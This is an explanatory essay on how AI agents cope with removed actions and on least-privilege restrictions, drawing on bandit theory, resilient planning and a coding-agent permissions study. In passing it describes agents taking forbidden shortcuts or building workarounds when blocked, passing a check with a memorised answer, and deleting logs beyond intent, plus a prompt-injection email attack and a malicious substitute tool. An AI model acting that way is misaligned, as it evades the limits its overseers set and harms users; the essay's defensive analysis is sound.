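The learner's total loss is 2. On the two days when X was open, the learner's loss was 1 and X's would have been 0, so the regret against X is 1. The regret against Y is also 1, and against Z it is −2. But a learner that preferred X, then Y, then Z would have had no loss on any day, so the regret against the best ranking is 2. Rankings are usually harder to match because they can combine the strengths of several actions.

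### What a learner can achieve

Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, give an algorithm that keeps the regret against every action to the order of √(TA ln K), where T is the number of rounds, K is the total number of actions, and A is the largest number available in any round. This is close to optimal, because no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(TA).

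The algorithm gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the estimated regret relative to that action. In each round, it picks an available action with probability proportional to its weight and leaves the weights of unavailable actions unchanged. Because the algorithm observes only the loss of the action it picks, it divides that loss by the probability of picking that action, which makes the loss estimates correct on average.

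Total regret of this order grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls. With 20 actions, five available at a time and an algorithm tuned in advance, the proven limit on total regret is about 547 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.05 per round. The limit per round falls to about 0.005 after a million rounds. A version that needs no tuning has a limit about 16 times as high, which is hardly better than the worst possible result after 10,000 rounds. Learners may do much better than these limits in practice, but the limits guarantee almost nothing for an agent that performs a task a few dozen times.

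The limit also gives little protection to actions that are rarely available. If an action is available in only 50 of 10,000 rounds, the regret against it can't exceed 50, so a learner could ignore it every time and still stay below 547. Nguyen and Mehta proved that under any algorithm with the best possible overall guarantee, some action's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds in which it was available. This could affect an action such as an emergency cancellation, which an agent seldom has but may badly need.

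A removal can do a lot of harm even when regret is low. If the adversary closes X on the one day when every other site is expensive, the regret against X excludes that day, and a ranking that prefers X would also have to use an expensive site. Regret measures only how well the learner used the remaining actions, so the value gap is needed to measure what the learner lost when an action disappeared.

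### Rankings and permanent removal

A learner can also keep its regret against the best ranking low if it has enough computing time. A method by Kleinberg and colleagues keeps a weight for every ranking and gives more weight to those that would have done well. The computation grows quickly because the number of rankings rises from 120 for five actions to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20.

There may be no fast method for large numbers of actions. Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets*, cite a proof by Kanade and Steinke that the problem is at least as hard as learning DNFs from examples. A DNF is a rule that joins several "and" conditions with "or", such as "(refundable and under €300) or (direct and under €340)". Computer scientists have long looked for an efficient way to learn such rules without finding one, but nobody has proved that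 none exists.

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that a computer can achieve quickly. The learner's total loss is at most K times that of the best ranking, plus a fixed amount of the order of K². With 20 tools, the learner's loss could be about 20 times that of the best ranking. If exactly one available action has zero loss in each round, the factor falls to the order of log A.

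Permanent removal makes the problem much easier, as Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta (2019), in *Dying Experts*, showed. Suppose website X closes for good, then Y does, and Z stays open. There are six rankings of the three sites, but they produce only four different patterns of behaviour:

- X, then Y, then Z
- X, then Z
- Y, then Z (both rankings that start with Y)
- Z throughout (both rankings that start with Z)

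With K actions, there are at most 2^(K−1) such patterns, or 524,288 for 20 actions. This simplification fails if sites can reopen, because any two different rankings order some pair of sites differently, and they lead to different choices on a day when only that pair is open.

Shayestehmanesh and colleagues avoid tracking every pattern separately by grouping rankings according to their highest-ranked available action, which gives at most K groups. When an action disappears, the algorithm redistributes its group's weight among the others by a fixed rule. The regret is of order √(mT ln K), where m is the number of times one or more actions disappear. The result assumes that the learner observes the loss of every available action. It applies better to a company retiring old interfaces than to a website that blocks agents only on some days.

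Tasks with several steps are even harder. In Kale, Lee and Pál's (2015) *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, a learner chooses a route through a network in each round while an adversary blocks some of the links. Keeping regret low against even a single route is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas. This remains true when a fixed random process, rather than an adversary, determines the blocked links and the losses.

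### Plans that survive k failures

A learner can make mistakes as long as they average out, which is little comfort to a user with one ticket to cancel. In 2023, Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, defined a k-resilient plan, which leaves the agent able to reach its goal as long as no more than k actions fail along the way. The agent may have to switch to a different sequence of actions, and it can't use a failed action again. The definition starts from individual states of the world:

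- A state in which the agent has reached its goal is k-resilient for every k.
- Any other state is 0-resilient if some plan leads from it to the goal.
- For k of at least 1, such a state is k-resilient if the agent has an action a that meets two conditions. If a works, the new state is k-resilient. If a fails, the current state is (k − 1)-resilient without a.

A k-resilient plan passes only through k-resilient states. In the paper's example, a traveller can get from town A to town G through B and D or through B and F, and both routes take three steps. From D, the traveller can drive to G, take a train or go round through F. The only way to continue from F is a single train. The route through D survives any two failures. If the train from F is cancelled, a traveller who has already reached F is stranded, and replanning can't help.

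The RESPLAN algorithm first finds an ordinary plan and then works backwards from its last step. At each step, it removes the action and looks for another plan from the same state that can survive k − 1 further failures. If there is none, RESPLAN marks the state as unsafe and looks for a plan that avoids it.

The number of cases grows quickly with k. With 30 actions, there are 31 possible sets of at most one failed action, 466 of at most two and 31,931 of at most four. RESPLAN may have to consider each set in many different states. Fault-tolerant planning, a closely related problem, is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest cases.

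Aineto and colleagues tested RESPLAN with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. They used 106 problems from planning competitions and 30 that they had built with plenty of spare equipment:

| Failures to survive | Competition problems with a plan found | Spare-equipment problems with a plan found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 of 106 | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | 12 of 106 | 29 of 30 |
| 3 | 0 of 106 | 21 of 30 |
| 4 | 0 of 106 | 9 of 30 |

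At each level, RESPLAN proved that between seven and nine of the competition problems had no such plan, and it ran out of time or memory on the rest. *Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (Rovetta, 2025), a short paper with the same title, proposes a quicker way to rule problems out. It uses landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true. If only two actions can bring about a landmark, no plan can survive the loss of both. *Improving Resilient Planning Through Landmarks and Regressed State Formulas* (Rovetta, Gerevini and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial improvements over RESPLAN.

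The guarantee assumes that a failed action changes nothing. A card payment can break this assumption by timing out after the bank has taken the money. If the assistant then uses its backup, the user pays twice.

### Deadlines and repeated failures

A plan can survive every failure and still finish too late. Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, study the case of a researcher who must reach a conference in Dubrovnik before its main event, while an adversary makes up to n changes to the flights or the programme. For one change, a computer must check that the researcher has a plan that, whatever the change, can be replaced with a new plan that still gets them there on time. Each further change adds another round of "whatever the change, there is a new plan", which raises the theoretical difficulty of the problem.

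An agent that runs for months may face any number of failures, so the total number it can tolerate is a poor measure of its resilience. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Schewe and colleagues, 2012) defines k-resilience as the ability to recover repeatedly from bursts of up to k faults, given enough time to recover between bursts. Its example is a 20-hour flight on which something fails every ten hours on average and repairs take 36 seconds. More than one fault would occur on 59.4% of flights, which is too many for a system that can tolerate only one in total. If the system can repair each fault, a second would occur during a repair on only about 0.2% of flights.

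These percentages apply to accidents. An attacker can cause the second fault during the repair, so the defender should focus on how large a burst the system can survive.

An agent's own actions can also cause failures. In *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators*, Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) plan for robots whose motors are more likely to fail the more they run. Their plans may avoid using a critical motor until the robot needs it. An agent could treat a backup service with a usage limit in the same way.

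### When people are unavailable

A payment may need an authorised person as well as a working tool. In access control, a workflow is a set of steps with rules about who may perform each one. A common rule is separation of duty, under which the person who creates a payment can't also approve it. Workflow resiliency, which Wang and Li introduced in 2007, asks whether the remaining staff can finish the workflow within the rules when up to t people are unavailable. Fong (2018), in *Results in Workflow Resiliency*, describes their three versions:

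- In static resiliency, the adversary removes people before the work starts.
- In decremental resiliency, it removes them gradually, and they don't come back.
- In dynamic resiliency, it can remove a different group of up to t people before each step, and those people return afterwards.

Suppose Ana and Ben may create payments, Ben and Cara may approve them, and at most one of them is away. The other two can complete a payment no matter who is missing at the start. If someone leaves partway through and stays away, the company can still complete the payment as long as Ana creates it whenever she is present, because Ben or Cara can then approve it.

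Dynamic resiliency fails. If Ana is away for the first step, Ben has to create the payment. If Ana then returns and Cara is away for the second step, Ben is the only approver present, and he can't approve his own payment. Here, as in the learning problem, temporary absences are harder to withstand than permanent ones because the adversary can choose a new target at each step.

Checking static resiliency is also easier in theory than checking the other two kinds, which are PSPACE-complete. With only three people and two steps, a person can check all three kinds by hand.

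### Checking a payment by hand

Suppose the travel assistant has three tools: search, card and transfer. Only search can find a fare, and either card or transfer can then pay for it. Assume a failed payment changes nothing.

Once the assistant has found a fare, it can try card. If card works, it has reached its goal, and if card fails, it can still try transfer. This state is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient, because the assistant has no other way to pay if both tools fail.

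At the start of the task, no plan reaches the goal if search fails. The task as a whole therefore doesn't tolerate one removal, even though the payment step does. Letting the assistant ask the user for a flight number would solve this, provided the payment tools can use that number.

Now suppose both payment tools use the same login to a company account:

| What the adversary removes | Card | Transfer | Can the assistant pay? |
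|---|---|---|---|
| The card tool | fails | works | yes |
| The transfer tool | works | fails | yes |
| The shared login | fails | fails | no |

A check that removes one tool at a time would still find the payment step 1-resilient. To avoid this mistake, a developer can list everything each route depends on:

card route = {card tool, login}

transfer route = {transfer tool, login}

The next task is to find the smallest set of items whose removal breaks every route. If that set has s members, the step tolerates s − 1 removals. With separate logins, the adversary has to remove two items, so the step tolerates one removal. It tolerates none if the routes share a login, or if two tools depend on one supplier, because removing one item is then enough.

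The shared login also matters for accidents. If each payment tool is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are unavailable 0.25% of the time. If they also share a login that fails 2% of the time, the assistant can't pay in

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.2%

of cases, about nine times as often. A third payment tool behind the same login would lower this only to about 2.0%. Giving the two original tools separate logins, each with the same 2% failure rate, would lower it to about 0.5%.

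### What the theory leaves out for language-model agents

Planning guarantees require a correct account of what each action does. A language-model agent usually has only the supplier's description of a tool, and it may encounter tools that nobody considered when checking the plan. Nguyen and Mehta's algorithm can handle new actions, but it learns an action's cost by trying it, which is dangerous if the tool moves money.

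The theories also assume that removals are visible. In the learning problem, the adversary reveals the available actions before each choice, and a resilient planner switches to its backup only after it detects a failure. A backup source of data would not have helped the agent that mistook half a sales table for the whole, because the agent did not know that data was missing.

Counting backups also misleads a developer if an attacker has replaced one of them. For example, an attacker might replace the transfer tool with a malicious one of the same name. The assistant would still seem to have two ways to pay, but if the card failed, it might send the user's bank details to the attacker.

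A resilient plan can still harm other people. If taking another team's credits reaches the goal, RESPLAN counts it as a valid backup unless the developer has excluded it. Workflow resiliency handles this better because it counts only plans that follow the rules, but someone still has to write a rule for every harm that matters.

A developer can also guarantee what an agent won't do, without promising that it will finish its task. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a system in which a foundation model proposes a robot's actions and a separate set of rules determines which of them the robot may carry out. The proof that the robot takes no hazardous action doesn't depend on the model. In one run, the system refused three of the model's 57 proposals. Four runs ended in a safe hold without any irreversible action.

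In a separate set of 1,000 trials with random action failures, the system always reached its goal, after a median of four planning episodes. When the researchers halved the success rate of actions, the median rose to 16. Repeated attempts would not help if someone had permanently removed the only action that could finish the task. The safety proof covers only harm that the robot's own actions cause, so it did not rule out the overheating of one component, which had another cause.

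## Whether fewer actions make an agent safer

The lunar robot's rules could stop a hazardous action even when the model proposed it. Computer security has long relied on the same reasoning. If an agent doesn't have an action, neither the agent nor an attacker can misuse it.

### Least privilege

The first part of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for controlling access to shared computers. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user has "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A faulty program can then do less damage, and if someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit.

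Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless a rule permits it. Mistakes under this principle usually lock out someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, whereas mistakes in a list of who to keep out usually let someone in, which can go unnoticed. This argument is weaker for AI agents because a clerk who can't open a file will probably complain, but an agent may find another route or make up an answer, so nobody learns of the mistake.

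The paper's first example is an airline whose reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings but can't print a passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the request has to go to a manager, who can still decide what to do.

Current guidance applies least privilege to AI. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that lists common security risks, warns against giving a model unnecessary tools, overly broad permissions or too much freedom to act without approval. In its example, an assistant only needs to summarise emails, but its plugin can also send them. An attacker sends an email instructing the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it.

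Either a read-only login or a plugin that can only read mail would prevent this. The developer could also require the user to press "send", which keeps the action but leaves the final decision to a person. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign agencies, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. It describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. An employee asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. If it had been unable to write to them, the deletion would have failed.

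### Worst outcomes and chosen outcomes

The case for restriction seems to support a stronger claim, that removing actions can never increase harm. The argument has two premises:

1. Every harmful outcome requires some action by the agent.
2. Removing actions only shrinks the set of outcomes the agent can cause.

If both are true, the worst outcome the agent can cause can't get any worse. Let H(a) be the harm that action a does, A the full action set and M the actions that remain. Then

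max H(a) over M ≤ max H(a) over A

because every action in M is also in A. But an agent doesn't normally choose the most harmful action available. If it chooses the one with the highest value for its task, removing that action can lead it to choose a more harmful one.

Suppose an agent has to save a report, but another file already has the same name. Asking the user what to do is worth 8 to the task and harms nobody. Overwriting the old file is worth 6 but does 20 of harm, because someone else needs it. Stopping is worth 0 and does no harm. An agent that considers only task value would behave as follows:

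| Action removed | Agent's choice | Task value | Actual harm | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ask | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Ask | Overwrite | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Overwrite | Ask | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and overwrite | Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing "ask" raises the actual harm from 0 to 20, while the worst possible harm stays at 20, which is consistent with the argument. Removing "overwrite" lowers the worst possible harm to 0 without making the agent any worse at the task.

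The worst case matters most when an attacker may take control of the agent. If an attacker controls the choice with probability q and always picks the most harmful action, the expected harm with all three actions is 20q. It is 20 for any q if "ask" is removed, and 0 if "overwrite" is removed. Removing an action therefore protects against the attacker and the agent's own bad choices when the action is dangerous, but not when it is harmless.

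The result also depends on whether the agent considers harm. If it subtracts λ times the harm from the task value, overwriting is worth 6 − 20λ. When λ is greater than 0.3, this value is negative, so an agent that can't ask will stop. In earlier experiments, many agents that faced a blocked route left the task unfinished, but others took a forbidden shortcut.

Removing actions does not increase harm if a developer removes every action whose harm is above some limit and keeps all the others. The agent can still choose its preferred action if that action is within the limit, and otherwise has to choose a less harmful one.

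Least privilege uses a different test, which is to remove the actions a task doesn't need. A developer listing what a file-saving agent needs might include writing files but leave out asking questions, and removing that action causes the harm here. This mistake doesn't follow from Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, because an agent whose job includes dealing with a file that already exists needs a way to ask.

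Removing the most harmful actions reliably makes an agent safer only if the developer knows how harmful each action is and the agent ranks the remaining actions in the same order as before. Actions that are harmless separately may also be harmful together. For example, an agent that can read a private email and post on a public website can publish the email.

Both premises can fail too. When Waymo's cars stopped during the blackout, some delayed emergency services. The first premise still holds if "stop" counts as an action, but then stopping is not always harmless. The second premise assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour when the agent loses an option.

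### When losing an option helps

Losing an option can't improve the best result an agent could achieve when acting alone, but it can in a negotiation, because the other side may respond differently. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions.

Suppose the travel assistant is negotiating with a hotel that would accept €250 rather than leave a room empty. The user would pay up to €300, and if the hotel knows this, it may hold out for €300. If the user limits the payment tool to €260 and the hotel can verify the limit, the hotel has to choose between €260 and an empty room. The user saves €40 because the assistant can't pay more.

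This works only if the hotel knows about the limit and believes that nobody will raise it. A hotel that doesn't know may keep demanding €300 and lose a booking that both sides wanted. Letting the assistant ask for more money also weakens the commitment, because the hotel can refuse to lower its price until the assistant asks. The user could avoid this by letting the assistant report that the negotiation has failed but not request a higher limit.

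Commitment can also deter attackers. If they know the assistant can't send money to a new account, they have little reason to trick it into doing so. One player in Kujur's grid games also did better after losing a move, but probably because the game became easier to learn.

### What restrictions cost coding agents

Even legitimate restrictions have a price, which Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured for coding agents. The researchers work for Accomplish AI, which also funded the study. They tested 12 agents, each consisting of a model and the program that runs it, on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are command-line tasks such as building software and setting up servers. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

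- The open policy gave the agent administrator rights, full internet access and permission to write to any folder.
- The second policy removed only the administrator rights.
- The strictest policy also limited internet access to a list of 205 domains, plus the address of the agent's own provider, and made most folders read-only.

The researchers based the policies on common company restrictions and on security controls published by the US standards agency NIST. The operating system enforced the policies, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent that tried something forbidden saw only an ordinary error, such as a message that a folder was read-only.

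The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 tasks, and the researchers wrote new solutions for another 32. Of the seven impossible tasks, six required the agent to put files in a read-only folder, and one required a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't on the list of permitted domains.

Agents still passed the Hugging Face task in 13 attempts, even though they couldn't download the necessary file. The task was to count the tokens in a dataset, and the agents gave the right number, which they may have memorised during training. The benchmark's checking program accepted the answer because it looked only at the number.

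The researchers had complete enough records to count blocked actions in 2,051 of the attempts under the strictest policy. Of these, 675 (33%) had at least one blocked action. Internet restrictions affected 500 attempts, missing administrator rights 283, and read-only folders 158, with some attempts affected by more than one of these. Attempts that hit an internet block averaged 10.5 blocked requests, though some of these were probably automatic retries by software the agent was using.

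The 12 agents' average success rate on all 89 tasks fell from 73.7% under the open policy to 59.4% under the strictest one. A little under half of this loss came from the seven impossible tasks. Losses ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures slightly overstate the losses because some of the benchmark's checks rejected valid solutions. For example, agents built a database program in a permitted folder, but the check searched for it only in the usual places.

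After correcting the checks, the researchers compared outcomes on the 82 tasks that were still possible:

| Outcome | Open policy | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights alone caused about three-quarters of the loss. Agents rarely gave up early in response to the restrictions, but the study counted a failure as an early stop only if the attempt was unusually short for that task. An agent that worked for a while and then admitted it was stuck would count as having a wrong solution, so the table doesn't show how often agents misled the user.

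Restrictions also raised every agent's average cost per task, by amounts ranging from 16.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167.3% for Grok 4.5, whose success rate fell the least. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the open and strictest policies. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a tool from source code or finding substitute data. The agent's success rate stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

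Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but not how many attacks or accidents they prevent, so the study can't show whether the restrictions are worthwhile. It covers only one benchmark. Agents might have wasted less effort if they had known the rules in advance, but the study didn't test this.

### Conditions for safe restriction

The file example suggests that before removing any action, the controller should work out which remaining action the agent would prefer and how much harm that action would do. If that action is harmful, the controller should remove it first.

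Refusing, asking and stopping should also stay available. Kujur's definition of a mask guarantees only that one action remains, and that action could be "pay". A safer rule, counting refusal as a way of stopping, is

{ask, stop} ⊆ M(h) for every h

This condition matches the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, which recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain. It also recommends that agents keep running their remaining functions when some fail.

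These options protect people only if someone answers the questions and stopping leaves things in a safe state. An attacker could also use a question to leak private data or mislead the user. The developer can reduce this risk by fixing in advance who receives questions and limiting how many the agent can send.

Changes to permissions need authorisation too. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that to know whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one must also check whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then who can change the rules for changing those permissions, and so on. The same applies to removing an agent's actions. For example, an agent's option to ask is only as secure as the control over who can remove it.

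Saltzer and Schroeder also count "unauthorized denial of use" as a security violation. Whether a denial is unauthorized depends on the wishes of the person who controls the information. A system that requires approval to grant permissions but lets anyone remove them would stop attackers from adding permissions without approval, but not from denying use by removing them.

The joint guidance says that agents must not change their own privileges and that operators should log privilege changes. It also recommends automatically restricting an agent that behaves unexpectedly. This can contain an attack, but an attacker could also provoke unexpected behaviour to trigger the restriction. The automatic restriction should therefore never remove the "ask" or "stop" actions.

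The timing of a removal also affects safety. Saltzer and Schroeder note that revoking access to a file while someone is using it may severely disrupt that person, but waiting may expose sensitive data. If the travel assistant loses its cancel tool after buying the new ticket but before cancelling the old one, the user is left with both. A controller should wait until the agent can stop safely, unless waiting would be more dangerous.

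Finally, the task should still be possible under the new restrictions. A company can test this before it deploys an agent by taking a solution known to work and running it with the restrictions in place. In the coding study, 83.5% of the additional failures on possible tasks involved the 32 tasks whose original solution no longer worked. On the other 50, the success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

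### Removing the dangerous action instead

One might reply that an agent that needs a safe alternative to a dangerous action shouldn't have the dangerous action at all. This is correct in the file example, because once the agent can't overwrite files, removing "ask" makes it fail the task but harms nobody.

Removing the dangerous action is also more reliable than adding an exit. If the user doesn't answer, asking is no longer worth 8, and an agent that ignores harm would overwrite the file even though it could stop. An attacker who controls the agent won't choose the exit either. In the tests of blocked coding agents, an escalation option reduced unsafe requests but didn't eliminate them.

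However, some tasks require an action that can do harm. The travel assistant needs a payment tool to buy a ticket, but it could use the same tool to pay far too much. Removing the tool would protect the user's money but prevent the assistant from buying tickets. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) therefore recommends both minimum permissions and human approval for high-impact actions.

A developer can often remove the dangerous uses of an action and keep the rest. OWASP suggests replacing a general tool that can run any command with one that only writes a particular file. Similarly, the payment service could accept only payments of up to €300 to approved airlines. M(h) would then include "pay" for a €290 fare but not for a €340 one. The service should enforce the limit itself, because a manipulated model might ignore an instruction to stay within it.

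At €340, the assistant still needs to ask the user or stop. It may also have dangerous actions that the developer has overlooked. Yao and colleagues found that automated searches can miss such actions, so the assistant needs a harmless alternative to them too.
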